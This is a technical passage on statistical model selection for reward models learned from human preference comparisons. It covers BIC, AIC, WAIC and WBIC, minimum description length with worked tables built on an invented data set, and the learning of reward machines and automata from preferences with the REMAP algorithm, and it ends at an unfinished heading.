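BIC approximates the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the labels averaged over a prior on the reward values. When n is large, only reward values within about 1/√n of the best fit make the labels nearly as probable as the best fit does. These values take up a share of the prior proportional to 1/√n in each of the D directions, so their overall share is proportional to n^(−D/2). The log of the marginal likelihood is then about −L − (D/2) ln n, and multiplying by −2 gives BIC. The approximation drops every term that does not grow with n, including the prior's density at the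 best fit. Roos and Zou found that adding terms of this kind back made selection much worse for Markov sources, because one of them can be a very large negative number at moderate sample sizes.

The n in BIC is the number of comparisons, not the number of time steps, because the model predicts labels and each comparison supplies one. Longer segments may make a label more informative, but BIC drops the terms that include this effect. In a hidden Markov model every step yields a measurement, so it is reasonable to count them all, as *Model-Based Clustering of Longitudinal Functional Data with Hidden Semi-Markov Models* (2026) does when it uses BIC to choose the number of states. For a reward model fitted to 1,000 pairs of 100-step segments, counting time steps would make n 200,000 instead of 1,000 and raise the penalty per parameter by 77%.

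### Scores for the invented comparisons

Another invented set of 1,000 comparisons uses the same four event labels, so the parameter counts are unchanged. Its labeler remembers one bit, whether the agent has the key.

| Model | Free reward values | Training loss (nats) | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window k = 0 | 3 | 560 | 1126 | 1140.7 |
| Window k = 1 | 15 | 545 | 1120 | 1193.6 |
| Window k = 2 | 63 | 505 | 1136 | 1445.2 |
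| Machine Q = 2 | 7 | 535 | 1084 | 1118.4 |
| Machine Q = 3 | 11 | 530 | 1082 | 1136.0 |

AIC is lowest for three states and BIC for two. Among the windows alone, AIC is lowest for k = 1 and BIC for k = 0. BIC favors smaller models here because it has a larger penalty for each extra reward value. AIC is lower for a larger model if each extra value reduces the training loss by more than 1 nat on average. For BIC, the threshold is half of ln n, which is 2.3 nats for 100 comparisons and 3.45 for 1,000.

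| Change | Loss reduction (nats) | Extra values | Reduction per extra value |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0 to k = 1 | 15 | 12 | 1.25 |
| k = 1 to k = 2 | 40 | 48 | 0.83 |
| k = 0 to Q = 2 | 25 | 4 | 6.25 |
| Q = 2 to Q = 3 | 5 | 4 | 1.25 |

A builder who tried only windows and trusted BIC would wrongly conclude that this labeler ignores the past. The window must store a whole label to keep one bit, and it still loses that bit a step later. It is penalized for 12 values but improves the fit less than the machine does with 4. A standard likelihood-ratio test would reject k = 0 in favor of k = 1 with a p-value of 0.003, while the two BIC scores, read as Bayesian odds, favor k = 0 by about 300 billion to one. Nearly all of those odds come from the penalty. Drton and Plummer themselves call BIC's approximations to model probabilities "rather crude".

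With more labels, BIC would begin to prefer k = 1 at around 5,000 comparisons. For every 1,000 comparisons, the real gain from k = 1 is about 9 nats, because 12 useless values would gain about 6 of the observed 15 nats by fitting mistakes in the labels.

Both scores also assume that each label is new evidence. A builder who added a mirror image of every comparison for training has to remove the copies before computing the scores, because they double L without adding information. With the copies left in, the window with the lowest AIC would be k = 2, at 2,146 against 2,210 for k = 1.

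### What the theory of Markov chains establishes

The classical problem most similar to choosing a window length is choosing the order of a Markov chain. A chain of order r is a random sequence in which the next symbol depends only on the last r symbols. With four symbols, it has 3 × 4^r free probabilities, and BIC penalizes each by (ln n)/2 nats, as it does each reward value.

*Markov Chain Order Estimation and χ2-divergence measure* (2009) credits Katz (1981) with showing that AIC's chance of choosing too high an order does not fall to zero as the sequence grows. For the windows here, that chance is small, about 2%. AIC adds twelve useless values only if they lower the training loss by more than 12 nats, and they typically lower it by 6.

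Csiszár and Shields proved in 2000 that, as the sample grows, BIC eventually selects the true order with probability 1, even with no upper limit on the orders considered. *On the minimal penalty for Markov order estimation* (van Handel, 2009) shows that a much smaller penalty, growing like ln ln n, is also enough if the largest order considered grows no faster than ln n. However, the constant from the proof is around a million, which makes this penalty impractical. Eventual correctness also doesn't guarantee good results with a few hundred observations. *Markov Chain Order Estimation* reports that BIC performs poorly on small samples and that AIC remains more popular partly for that reason.

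A fixed window uses as many parameters for uninformative histories as for informative ones. Variable-length chains, also called context trees, avoid some of this waste by looking back further after some symbols than after others, and BIC recovers a finite tree as the sequence grows. To track the key, a tree can stop looking back at the most recent key, since nothing earlier matters. This only reduces the number of contexts from 16 to 13 at a depth of two steps, and from 64 to 40 at three. A tree cannot merge "trap, then nothing" with "nothing, then trap" as the two-state machine does, although neither contains a key.

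All these results assume that the chain is observed directly. Each step shows which symbol followed which context, so the best-fitting probabilities are the observed frequencies, and Csiszár and Shields's proof relies on that explicit formula. A labeler, in contrast, never reports the reward of a step. Each label carries at most one bit about the difference between two sums of many rewards, so 1,000 comparisons carry at most 1,000 bits, while a sequence of 200,000 steps over four symbols can carry up to 400,000.

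If a combination of events occurs equally often in both segments of every pair, its reward value cancels, so the labels can't determine it. A rare combination may have no finite best-fit value. For example, if "trap after treasure after key" occurs in only three comparisons, each time in the preferred segment, the training loss keeps falling as its reward value grows. Both cases violate the assumptions used to derive AIC and BIC, which are that the loss has a minimum at finite parameter values and curves upward in every direction around it.

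Otherwise, windows are the easy case, because a window table is an ordinary logistic regression on the differences in event counts between the two segments. As long as those differences are not collinear, the standard theory applies, and twice the log-likelihood gain from adding useless values follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per added value. The 2% above comes from that distribution.

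### Surplus states

A two-state machine fitted to labels from a Markov reward can match the true reward in two ways. It can stay in its first state forever, so that the second state's four reward values affect no prediction, or it can assign the same rewards in both states, so that all 256 transition tables predict equally well. Either way, part of the model can take any value, and no number of comparisons would determine it.

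The chi-squared theory holds for a machine with a fixed transition table, because the model is then a logistic regression. A given two-state table adds four reward values to the Markov model. If the labels do not depend on the past, AIC selects the larger model 9% of the time. But the builder's program keeps the best of the 240 tables that ever leave the first state, and the best of 240 gains does not follow a chi-squared distribution. The error rate must therefore be above 9%, but the theory does not give its exact value.

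This makes AIC's choice of three states in the invented set doubtful. The third state added four values and lowered the loss by 5 nats. For one fixed table, four values with no real effect would lower the loss by at least that much 4% of the time. For the best of ten independent tables, the chance would be 34%, and the search for a three-state machine covers 531,441 tables.

BIC is safer, at least with 1,000 comparisons. A given table has to gain 13.8 nats, which happens by chance about 0.0015% of the time, so the chance that any of the 240 tables does so is at most 0.4%. With 100 comparisons that limit rises to 25%, which is too high to be reassuring. These figures use the chi-squared approximation far out in its tail, where it is least reliable, so simulated labels are a better guide. Neither score penalizes the choice of table, but description length does.

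Fixing a table is not an option for recurrent networks. An LSTM with a one-number state that reads four event labels has 24 parameters in its update rule and one weight that carries the state into the reward. If labels do not depend on the past, the best weight is zero, and the other 24 parameters can then take any values without changing the predictions. A model is called singular if different parameter values can give the same predictions, so that the loss is flat in some directions around the best fit. In *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, Watanabe (2012) lists neural networks and hidden Markov models as singular, and adds that any model with hidden variables or grammatical rules tends to be singular.

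A flat direction changes the marginal likelihood. In place of D/2, the multiplier of ln n becomes a number λ, the learning coefficient, and the penalty in nats is

λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n

where m is a whole number called the multiplicity. In a regular model λ is D/2 and m is 1, which gives half of BIC's penalty term, as it should. The simplest memory has two weights, w from the past into the state and v from the state into the reward, and only their product affects predictions. If the true product is zero, every point on the lines v = 0 and w = 0 fits perfectly. Watanabe's formulas then give λ = 1/2 and m = 2. With 1,000 comparisons the penalty is 3.45 − 1.93, or about 1.5 nats, where BIC's count of two parameters gives 6.9.

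Drton and Plummer measured the effect by simulation. Their model was a mixture of two normal distributions with three free parameters (the two means and the mixing weight). They drew 200 samples at each size, from 50 to 100 observations, and computed the marginal likelihoods directly. When the data came from two well-separated distributions, twice the log marginal likelihood, measured against the truth, fell by 2.98 for each unit of ln n, close to the 3 that BIC assumes. When the data came from a single normal distribution, which made the second component surplus, it fell by only 1.62, compared with the 1.5 that the theory predicts.

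By Bayesian standards, then, BIC penalizes extra memory too heavily. Drton and Plummer give the same explanation for why BIC tends to choose too small a rank in reduced-rank regression, which is a linear network with one narrow hidden layer. With five outputs and three inputs, a network with one hidden unit has λ = 7/2 if the unit is needed and 3/2 if it is not.

A penalty that looks too heavy may in fact be too light. In a hidden Markov model, a surplus state can duplicate an existing one, and the chain can split its visits between the two copies in any proportion. Gassiat and Rousseau (2012), in *About the posterior distribution in hidden Markov models*, note that the likelihood ratio is unbounded even in a test of one hidden state against two. An unnecessary second state can therefore improve the fit by more than any chi-squared distribution allows.

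In practice, selecting too many states seems to be a more common error for hidden Markov models than selecting too few. *Hidden Markov Models for Multivariate Panel Data* (2024) found that BIC and AIC tend to select more states than necessary. *Improved order selection method for hidden Markov models* (2024) ran sets of 100 trials on simulated data with three true states. BIC selected three states in every trial when the data fitted the model's assumptions, but four in every trial when the data included outliers. In one set where the transition probabilities varied, it selected four states in 98 of 100 trials. The extra state accounted for data that the three-state model fitted poorly. This is a serious concern for reward models, because people's labels contain lapses and people differ from each other.

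AIC and BIC are useless for choosing among the networks used in practice because those networks have so many parameters. A coin-flip model with no parameters has a BIC of 693 on 500 comparisons. The Markov reward network that Hejna and Sadigh trained on data sets of that size has 69,889 parameters, so its AIC is at least 139,778 and its BIC at least 434,000, even if it predicts every label perfectly. Both scores would choose the smallest candidate network regardless of the labels.

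### What the theory still supports

The Bayesian derivation is only one reason to use BIC, since many other penalties would also identify the smallest true model in the long run. *Consistency of the Bayesian Information Criterion for Model Selection* (2026) proves that, under explicit assumptions, BIC recovers the smallest adequate model in factor analysis, even though its penalty is not the Bayesian one there. Factor analysis is a singular model that explains many measurements by a few hidden factors.

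*Event-Study Designs for Discrete Outcomes with Latent Transition Heterogeneity* (2026) gives a similar guarantee for the number of hidden types in a population. The guarantee holds for each fixed truth as the data grow, but at any given sample size errors can remain if two types are nearly alike. The same is true of a reward machine whose two states give almost the same rewards. Suppose the second state improves predictions by 0.01 nats per comparison. On 1,000 comparisons, the training loss falls by about 12 nats, 10 from real improvement and 2 from fitting noise. BIC requires 13.8, so it rejects the second state.

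The theory for hidden Markov models has gaps. In *Consistent order estimation and minimal penalties*, Gassiat and van Handel (2010) proved that BIC consistently estimates the number of components in certain mixtures, but noted that nobody knew whether it does the same for the number of states in a hidden Markov model, even with a known upper limit. *Consistent order estimation for nonparametric Hidden Markov Models* (2016) still described the problem as widely open. Yonekura and colleagues prove that BIC is consistent and AIC is not for nested candidate models, provided that the data can determine every parameter of the larger models, including parameters the true model does not need. Their analysis excludes the choice of the number of states. Results on that choice are strongest when the measurements come from a finite set of symbols. Chen, Fuh and Kao (2024) recount in *Determine the Number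 of States in Hidden Markov Models via Marginal Likelihood* that several penalized scores are provably consistent in this case.

A reward machine's transitions follow the event labels, so a given transition table determines the state at every step. This makes it easier to analyze than a hidden Markov model, but the lack of a measurement at each step makes it harder. Because of these differences, none of these theorems applies to it without modification.

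### Repairs for singular models

WAIC, the widely applicable information criterion, replaces the parameter count in AIC with a quantity that the builder can measure. It uses the posterior distribution, the range of parameter settings that remain plausible after the labels, in place of one best fit. The builder draws many settings from the posterior and computes the probability p that each gives to each recorded label. Then

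WAIC = T + V/n

Here T is the average over comparisons of −ln(mean of p), and V is the sum over comparisons of the variance of ln p, both taken over the sampled settings. If half the settings give a label a probability of 0.8 and half give it 0.6, that comparison adds 0.021 to V. A thousand comparisons like it would make V about 21, as if the model had 21 parameters. Parameters that don't affect any prediction add nothing to V.

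Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion*, proved that WAIC agrees with Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation in large samples, for singular models as well as regular ones. WAIC is therefore suited to choosing models that predict well. But like leave-one-out, it tends to accept useless parameters, so a low WAIC for a model with memory is weak evidence that labelers use memory. WAIC also assumes that labels are independent, which is false when one person provides many of them.

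WBIC, from Watanabe's 2012 paper, extends BIC to singular models. It is the average of the total training loss L over a flattened posterior, in which every label's probability is raised to the power 1/ln n. With 1,000 comparisons the power is 0.145, so the labels count about as much as 145 would. This power is chosen so that each parameter in a regular model adds (ln n)/2 to the average loss. WBIC then equals the minimum of L plus (D/2) ln n, which is half of BIC. In a singular model the average loss rises by about λ ln n instead, and the builder doesn't need to know λ. WBIC takes one sampling run per model, which is far less computation than the marginal likelihood requires.

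Singular BIC, which Drton and Plummer proposed, uses the learning coefficients directly. The difficulty is circular: the right penalty for a two-state model depends on whether the truth has one state or two, which is what the builder wants to find out. Their solution is to compute a score for each possible truth and average the scores, with weights that depend on how well the smaller models do. For two candidate models, write A for the approximate marginal likelihood of the smaller, and B₁ and B₂ for that of the larger if the smaller is true and if it is not. The larger model's score is the logarithm of

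½ (−b + √(b² + 4AB₁)), with b = A − B₂

In the mixture example, λ is 1/2 for a single normal distribution. For the two-component model, it is 3/4 if one component is surplus and 3/2 if both are real. Suppose there are 1,000 observations and the second component lowers the training loss by 3 nats. BIC then selects one component by a margin of 3.9 nats. Singular BIC selects two by a margin of 0.4 nats, because it penalizes the larger model by 6.1 nats instead of 10.4.

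*Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (2019) reports that singular BIC can outperform WBIC when the coefficients it needs are known, but that few are. Singular BIC's approximation error stays bounded as n grows, while WBIC's can grow like √(ln n). But a builder with an LSTM reward would need the coefficient for that network inside a Bradley-Terry model, for every smaller memory that might be the true one, so WBIC is the more practical choice.

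Chen and colleagues choose the number of states in a hidden Markov model by maximizing the marginal likelihood, which they compute by integrating over the parameters and hidden states instead of approximating it from the best fit. They prove that this choice is consistent, including for normally distributed measurements with unequal variances. BIC fails in that case because an extra state can fit a single observation and make the likelihood unbounded.

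The same idea is easy to apply to a small reward machine, where the hidden part is the transition table. With two states, the integral over the table is a sum over 256 possible tables, and fixing the table reduces the model to a logistic regression with at most seven free values. For an LSTM with 230,209 parameters, the integral, like WAIC and WBIC, depends on samples from a posterior that no sampler can explore fully, so the scores may differ between runs by more than the gain from memory.

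## Description length as a price on memory

Unlike AIC and BIC, description length penalizes a reward machine's transition table as well as its reward values. Jorma Rissanen introduced the principle in 1978. Under it, the best model is the one that encodes the data in the fewest bits, counting the bits that describe the model itself.

For a reward model, the data to be encoded are the labels. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the same 1,000 pairs of segments, but only the sender knows which segment the labeler chose in each pair. Without a model, the sender needs one bit per label, or 1,000 bits. A reward model that predicts the choices shortens the encoding of the labels, but the sender must then also send the model. More memory is worth adding only if it saves more bits on the labels than it adds to the description of the model.

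### Why minus log probability is a code length

The receiver must be able to tell where one codeword ends and the next begins, so no codeword may be the start of another. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, gives the example of coding a as 0, b as 10 and c as 11. The codeword 0 rules out half of all other possible codewords, and 10 and 11 rule out a quarter each, so no fourth codeword can be added. In general, a codeword of L bits rules out a share 2^(−L), and the Kraft inequality states that these shares cannot add up to more than 1.

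Probabilities also add up to 1, so every probability distribution corresponds to a code in which an outcome of probability P takes −log₂ P bits, and every code corresponds to a distribution. Code lengths must be whole numbers, but if the sender encodes all the labels as one message, rounding adds at most one bit to the whole message (Blier and Ollivier, 2018, *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*).

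If a model gives segment A a 73% chance, the label takes 0.45 bits to encode when the labeler chooses A and 1.89 bits when the labeler chooses B. These are the log losses of 0.31 and 1.31 nats from earlier, divided by 0.693. A training loss of 560 nats therefore corresponds to a message of 808 bits.

Short messages are unlikely to arise by chance. Grünwald shows that, for any code fixed in advance, the probability of shortening coin-flip labels by more than k bits is below 2^(−k). The probability of saving more than 20 bits is therefore less than one in a million.

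### A two-part code for a reward machine

A two-part code states the model first and then the labels. For a reward machine, the sender has to describe a table of next states and a table of rewards. With Q states, E event labels, D free reward values, n comparisons and a training loss of L nats, the total in bits is

Q × E × log₂ Q + (D/2) × log₂ n + L / 0.693

Specifying each next state means picking one of Q states, which takes log₂ Q bits. The number of bits for a reward value follows from an example in which Grünwald chooses the order, or memory length, of a Markov chain over two symbols. Each parameter there is a frequency, which the sender could state as a count between 0 and n, using log₂(n + 1) bits. But n observations determine a frequency only to within about 1/√n, so half of those bits describe noise. Dropping them leaves ½ log₂ n bits, or about 5 bits for 1,000 comparisons. Five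 bits distinguish 32 levels, so rewards between −4 and 4 would come in steps of 0.25.

The totals below are for the invented data set with the labeler who remembers one bit. Entries are rounded separately, so some rows are off by one.

| Model | Labels | Reward values | Next states | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window k = 0 | 808 | 15 | 0 | 823 |
| Window k = 1 | 786 | 75 | 0 | 861 |
| Window k = 2 | 729 | 314 | 0 | 1,042 |
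| Machine Q = 2 | 772 | 35 | 8 | 815 |
| Machine Q = 3 | 765 | 55 | 19 | 838 |

The two-state machine has the shortest total description length, by about 8 bits. The window with k = 2 fits best, but describing it takes more than the 1,000 bits needed to encode the labels with no model. The third state, selected using AIC, shortens the encoding of the labels by 7 bits but lengthens the description of the machine by 31.

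Including the table's description length in the score also protects against selecting a model with memory when the true reward is Markov. In that case, by the same chi-squared approximation as before, the chance that any of the 240 two-state tables beats the Markov model is at most 0.002% with 1,000 comparisons and 0.15% with 100. The bounds for BIC were 0.4% and 25%.

### What eight bits are worth

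The margin is 1% of the message length. Suppose the machine gives a segment a 95% chance of being chosen, the Markov reward gives it 50%, and the labeler chooses it. If the labeler had chosen the other segment by mistake, the machine's message would be 4.2 bits longer and the Markov message would be the same length. Two such mistakes among 1,000 labels would eliminate the machine's lead.

A code length is the negative base-2 logarithm of a probability, so the two-state code being 8.1 bits shorter means that it gives the recorded labels about 280 times the probability that the Markov code gives them. A builder who thought the two models equally plausible beforehand should now favor the two-state model by about 280 to 1.

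This does not mean that a Markov labeler would produce such labels only once in 280 times, because the Markov total includes 15 bits for stating three reward values that such a labeler already has. The best-fitting values encode the labels in 808 bits, 7 fewer than the two-state total. A significance test gives much stronger evidence for memory. Four extra values lowered the loss by 25 nats, and even after multiplying by 240 for the search, the chi-squared approximation puts the chance of such a gain under a Markov reward below one in ten million. The test measures only whether the past matters at all. For the two-state model to have the shorter code length, describing how the past matters must save more bits than the description uses, and with this many labels it only just does.

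### Normalized maximum likelihood

The two-part code reserves a separate message for every table and every reward level, although 1,000 labels are too few to distinguish many of them. Normalized maximum likelihood avoids this waste. It starts with the highest probability that any reward in the family assigns to each possible set of labels. These maximum probabilities add up to more than 1, so dividing each by their sum gives a probability distribution, and therefore a code. The code length is the training loss in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of the sum. Grünwald calls this logarithm the complexity of the model.

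In the smallest example, a labeler sees the same pair twice, and the model can give segment A any fixed probability. It can give AA or BB a probability of up to 1, and AB or BA up to 1/4. These maximum probabilities sum to 2.5, so the complexity is log₂ 2.5 ≈ 1.32 bits. Consistent answers take 1.32 bits to encode and inconsistent ones take 3.32, compared with 2 bits for either at one bit per label.

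For a reward machine, the highest probability is taken over all transition tables as well as all reward values, so the complexity accounts for the search over tables. The complexity of the two-state family is at most 8 bits more than that of its most complex single table, and the difference is smaller if some tables make nearly the same predictions. Yuri Shtarkov proved in 1987 that this code has the smallest possible worst-case regret, where regret is the number of extra bits it uses compared with the best fit in hindsight. Its regret is the same for every set of labels, so it does not favor any reward in the family.

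The drawback is that the sum has 2^1,000 terms for 1,000 comparisons. Grünwald notes that it usually needs numerical evaluation, which is often difficult. For regular models, a standard approximation again gives a penalty of half of log₂ n per parameter, plus a constant that depends on the form of the model and can matter in small samples.

The method fails for large networks. If a network can reproduce any set of labels on 500 comparisons, the highest probability it can give each set is 1. The sum over all possible sets is then 2^500, and the message takes 500 bits whatever the labeler did. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, describe a general version that weights the parameter settings. A builder could use it to favor small network weights, but the choice of weighting then becomes part of the code.

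### Predictive coding for recurrent networks

A network's description is far too long if each weight takes the usual 32 bits. The LSTM reward with 230,209 parameters would need 7.4 million bits to describe 500 labels. Better codes for weights exist. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts experiments with LSTMs on strings of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, a task that requires counting. Training with the usual weight penalties missed the correct solution even when it was reachable, and only description length had its minimum at that solution. But that minimum is hard to find, and in an earlier attempt with recurrent networks, the search failed on a more complex language.

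Predictive coding, also known as prequential or online coding, never states the weights. With 1,000 comparisons, a builder could do it like this:

1. Put the comparisons in random order and encode the first 32 labels at one bit each.
2. Train the model on those 32 comparisons and use its predictions to encode labels 33 to 64.
3. Train on the first 64 and encode labels 65 to 128, and go on doubling up to label 1,000.
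4. Add up the bits.

The receiver can repeat every training run using the same random seed and the labels already decoded, so the sender transmits only the encoded labels. Each memory size needs five training runs, the same number as five-fold cross-validation.

The calculation does not include a parameter count, but it still penalizes extra parameters because they make early predictions worse. As in cross-validation, each useless parameter adds about 1/(2i) nats to the loss on the next comparison after i comparisons. With retraining after each comparison, these losses add up to about 3.5 nats, or 5 bits, over 1,000 comparisons, the same penalty as in the two-part code. Held-out loss after training on all the data includes only the last and smallest of these terms.

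Blier and Ollivier applied predictive coding to deep networks that classify images. Without a model, the labels of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes take 166,000 bits. A two-part code with 32-bit weights took more than 428 million bits for the weights alone. A variational code, which sends a distribution over the weights instead of precise values, took 89,000 bits in total, and predictive coding took 45,300. Large networks can therefore give short descriptions of data despite having many parameters.

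*Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL* (Bornschein, Li and Hutter, 2022) reports an experiment similar to the problem of needless memory. Each image overlaid three handwritten digits in red, green and blue, and the label was always the red digit. After training on 100,000 images, networks that saw one, two or three colors had nearly the same held-out loss, so that loss could not be used to tell whether green and blue belonged in the model. The predictive code was about 300 nats shorter for the network that saw only red. Almost all of this difference arose in the first 2,000 or so images, before the other networks had learned to ignore the irrelevant colors. A reward network that receives a useless history must also learn to ignore it, but preference labels are far noisier than digit labels, so the gap would probably be smaller.

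Small training sets also make networks overconfident, which lengthens the code for reasons unrelated to memory. One procedure Bornschein and colleagues tested sets aside 10% of the data at each stage to fit a single scaling factor for the network's outputs. In a Bradley-Terry model, that factor multiplies all the rewards.

Early losses can hide a large network's later gains. One of Blier and Ollivier's networks predicted better than chance after 1,000 images but needed 5,000 before its total code length fell below that of using no model. A set of 500 comparisons might end before an LSTM catches up. Blier and Ollivier address this by letting the code switch models partway. A builder could encode the first labels with a Markov reward and the rest with an LSTM, and specifying which of five blocks the switch occurs at takes less than 3 bits. If the shortest code switches at label 513, memory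 improves predictions, but only once about 500 labels are available.

The length of a predictive code also depends on the training procedure. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) describes the total code length as the information in a data set relative to a learning algorithm. If LSTM training stalls, the LSTM can get a long code even if the labeler uses memory. Overlapping segments cause the same leak as in cross-validation, because an early label can reveal a later one.

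In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) find the part of the message that describes the model by subtracting the final training loss from the predictive total. They prove that, on average, this difference is at least the description length of the trained weights, measured against the weights that the same training would produce from other labels. Across 540 image networks, the difference had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between training and test loss. The proof requires a network that fits its training labels nearly perfectly without memorizing them. A good reward model should not fit a labeler's mistakes, so for preference data the difference is only a rough guide to how much the model has learned.

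### When the verdict depends on the code

The main objection to description length is that the result can depend on the code. Grünwald warns that a hypothesis may have a long description in one code and a short one in another, so the procedure is "in danger of becoming arbitrary". *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) makes the same point about two-part and variational codes, which both need a "seemingly arbitrary prior".

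The invented data set shows how serious this is. The 8-bit lead assumes 5 bits per reward value and 1 bit per next state. Each reward value would take 10 bits if stated as a count, as above, or 8 bits if stored in an ordinary byte. Each next state would take 3 bits in a fixed format with room for eight states. Alternatively, the sender could treat staying in the same state as the default and list only the exceptions. The key machine has one exception, which takes 6.2 bits to state, including the number of exceptions. The sender might also have to state Q, which takes 1 bit if Q = 1 and 3 bits if Q = 2 in Grünwald's simple code for whole numbers.

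The next table gives the two-state machine's lead over the Markov reward in bits. A negative number means the Markov reward is ahead. The columns for 500 and 2,000 comparisons assume that the real gain per comparison stays the same.

| Code | 500 comparisons | 1,000 comparisons | 2,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of log₂ n bits per reward, 1 bit per next state | −6 | 8 | 39 |
| The same, and stating Q | −8 | 6 | 37 |
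| Listing exceptions | −5 | 10 | 41 |
| 3 bits per next state | −22 | −8 | 23 |
| 8 bits per reward | −21 | −4 | 29 |
| log₂(n + 1) bits per reward | −24 | −12 | 17 |

With 500 comparisons, all six codes select the Markov reward. With 1,000, three of them select memory, and with 2,000, all six select two states. Grünwald reports that, for Markov chains and many other model families, any code that stays the same at all sample sizes eventually selects the true model, but how soon depends on the code. He also stresses that preferring simple models in small samples is a strategy and does not imply a belief that the world is simple.

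The builder should fix the code before seeing the labels, because a code designed afterwards could assign the recorded labels the single codeword 1, making message length useless for comparing models. Trying many versions causes a milder form of the same problem. If the builder tunes an LSTM over 50 training settings and reports the shortest message, the sender must also state which setting produced it, which takes 5.6 bits and would erase most of an 8-bit lead. *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* (2024) counts the architecture, optimizer and settings as part of the model, and suggests the length of the program's source code as an upper limit on the bits needed to describe them. Those bits nearly cancel when two LSTMs differ only in the size of their state, but not when an LSTM is compared with a reward machine.

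The builder should also report the margin in bits, preferably under two or three codes chosen in advance, and treat a margin that changes sign between codes as a tie. For small tables and machines, normalized maximum likelihood is the best choice when its normalizing sum can be computed, because it has a worst-case guarantee and does not depend on the parameterization. If only a two-part code is practical, 5 bits per reward is easier to defend than 8 or 10, since the extra bits encode differences too small to detect with 1,000 labels.

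## Finding the smallest automaton when comparisons contain mistakes

A description length can rank reward machines only after a search has found good candidates. Most methods for learning automata look for the smallest machine that reproduces every observation exactly, rather than weighing size against errors. This works well if the observations contain no mistakes, but people's choices between segments always contain some.

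### Exact search

Xu and colleagues infer a reward machine from the rewards that an agent receives at each step. Their exact method starts with Q = 1 state and writes a logical formula that has a solution only if some one-state machine reproduces all the recorded rewards. A SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values that make a formula true, then looks for a solution. If none exists, the method repeats this with Q = 2, then Q = 3, and so on until it finds a solution, which specifies the machine.

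A typical formula has one variable for each combination of state, label and next state. The variable is true if the label takes the machine from the first state to the next. For a machine with three states and four labels, the formula needs 36 variables. It also requires exactly one next state for each of the 12 pairs of state and label.

Comparisons give less information than rewards, but the same search applies. A machine agrees with a comparison if it gives the preferred segment the higher total reward. Once the transition table is fixed, each comparison is a linear inequality in the reward values, and a computer can quickly check whether any reward values satisfy all the inequalities. Checking every table is feasible for two or three states, but four states and four labels already give 4.3 billion tables. E. Mark Gold proved in 1978 that finding the smallest consistent automaton is NP-hard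 in general. Xu and colleagues report that SAT solvers do not scale to large problems either, so they use a polynomial-time heuristic.

If the data contain no mistakes, exact search never returns more states than the true machine has, because the true machine reproduces all the data. It may return too few states if the data never exercise part of the machine, but more data correct this. A single mistake removes this upper limit on size, because the true machine no longer fits the data.

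### REMAP

*Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri, 2023) presents REMAP, an algorithm that learns a Moore machine from preferences instead of rewards. A Moore machine is an automaton whose output depends on the state it has just reached. Reward machines can be converted to Moore machines and back, but the number of states may change. For example, the two-state Key machine becomes a Moore machine with three states: no key, key, and key at the treasure.

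REMAP builds on L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987. In L*, a teacher gives the value of any label sequence the algorithm submits. In REMAP, the teacher says only which of two sequences has the higher value, or that they are equal. The teacher also answers equivalence queries. Given a complete machine, it either confirms the machine or returns a counterexample, a sequence that the machine values wrongly, along with the sequence's true value.

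Suppose there are only two labels, key and treasure. A sequence has the value 1 if it ends in treasure and contains an earlier key, and 0 otherwise. REMAP could learn this rule as follows:

1. It starts a table with the empty sequence and the sequences "key" and "treasure". It does not know their values, so it enters a variable for each. Hsiung and colleagues call this a symbolic observation table.
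2. The teacher ranks all three sequences as equal, so REMAP replaces their variables with a single one, x. This step, called unification, keeps the number of variables no higher than the number of possible values.
3. All rows are now the same, which suggests a machine with one state. A constraint solver chooses a value for x that satisfies every inequality so far. There are none yet, so suppose it chooses 0.
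4. The teacher rejects this machine and returns the sequence "key, treasure" with the value 1. REMAP adds the sequence and its beginnings to the table, along with their one-label extensions, and asks for more preferences. The sequences with value 1 receive a second variable, y, with y > x.
5. The empty sequence and "key" both have the entry x, but adding treasure gives x in one case and y in the other. They can't share a state, so REMAP adds a column for "followed by treasure".

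| Sequence so far | As it stands | Followed by treasure |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | x | x |
| Key | x | y |
| Key, treasure | y | y |

The three rows differ, so the machine has three states. The solver sets y to 1, the value the teacher gave, and x to 0, the only lower value. The teacher confirms the machine.

Hsiung and colleagues prove that REMAP always ends with the smallest Moore machine that matches the teacher. Each rejected machine reveals a missing state or the value of a variable, so the teacher answers at most n + V − 1 equivalence queries if the true machine has n states and V possible outputs. In the example, the limit is four and REMAP used two. The number of preference queries grows no faster than mn² ln(mn²), where m is the length of the longest counterexample.

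Hsiung and colleagues ran two experiments on 14 tasks, four in an office gridworld and ten in a crafting gridworld, with a program as the teacher. The first tested whether REMAP learns the correct machine. With exact equivalence queries, it did so every time. They also ran a version, 100 times per task, in which the teacher cannot check a whole machine and instead tests it on random sequences. As the teacher tested more sequences per query, the share of runs that ended in a correct machine rose to 1, and the reward lost by agents trained on the learned machines fell to 0.

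In the other experiment, the exact version needed about 0.2114 N ln N preference queries for N different sequences in the table. With 1,000 sequences, that is about 1,460 queries, while L* would need exactly 1,000 values.

These guarantees depend on conditions that human labelers rarely meet. The teacher's preferences must form one consistent ranking, and Hsiung and colleagues leave inconsistent answers to future work. The proofs also assume that every counterexample comes with its true value, but people are asked for comparisons because they find numerical values hard to give. Testing on random sequences has the same problem, since the teacher must know their values. Hsiung and colleagues' formula gives 380 test sequences for 95% confidence that a machine needing four equivalence queries has an error rate below 5%.

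REMAP's teacher also ranks sequences by the machine's output at the end, whereas a Bradley-Terry labeler ranks segments by their total rewards. In the Key task, the total rises with every step in the treasure, so a machine that output the total would need a state for every possible total, and no finite machine has enough states for sequences of every length.

### How mistakes add states

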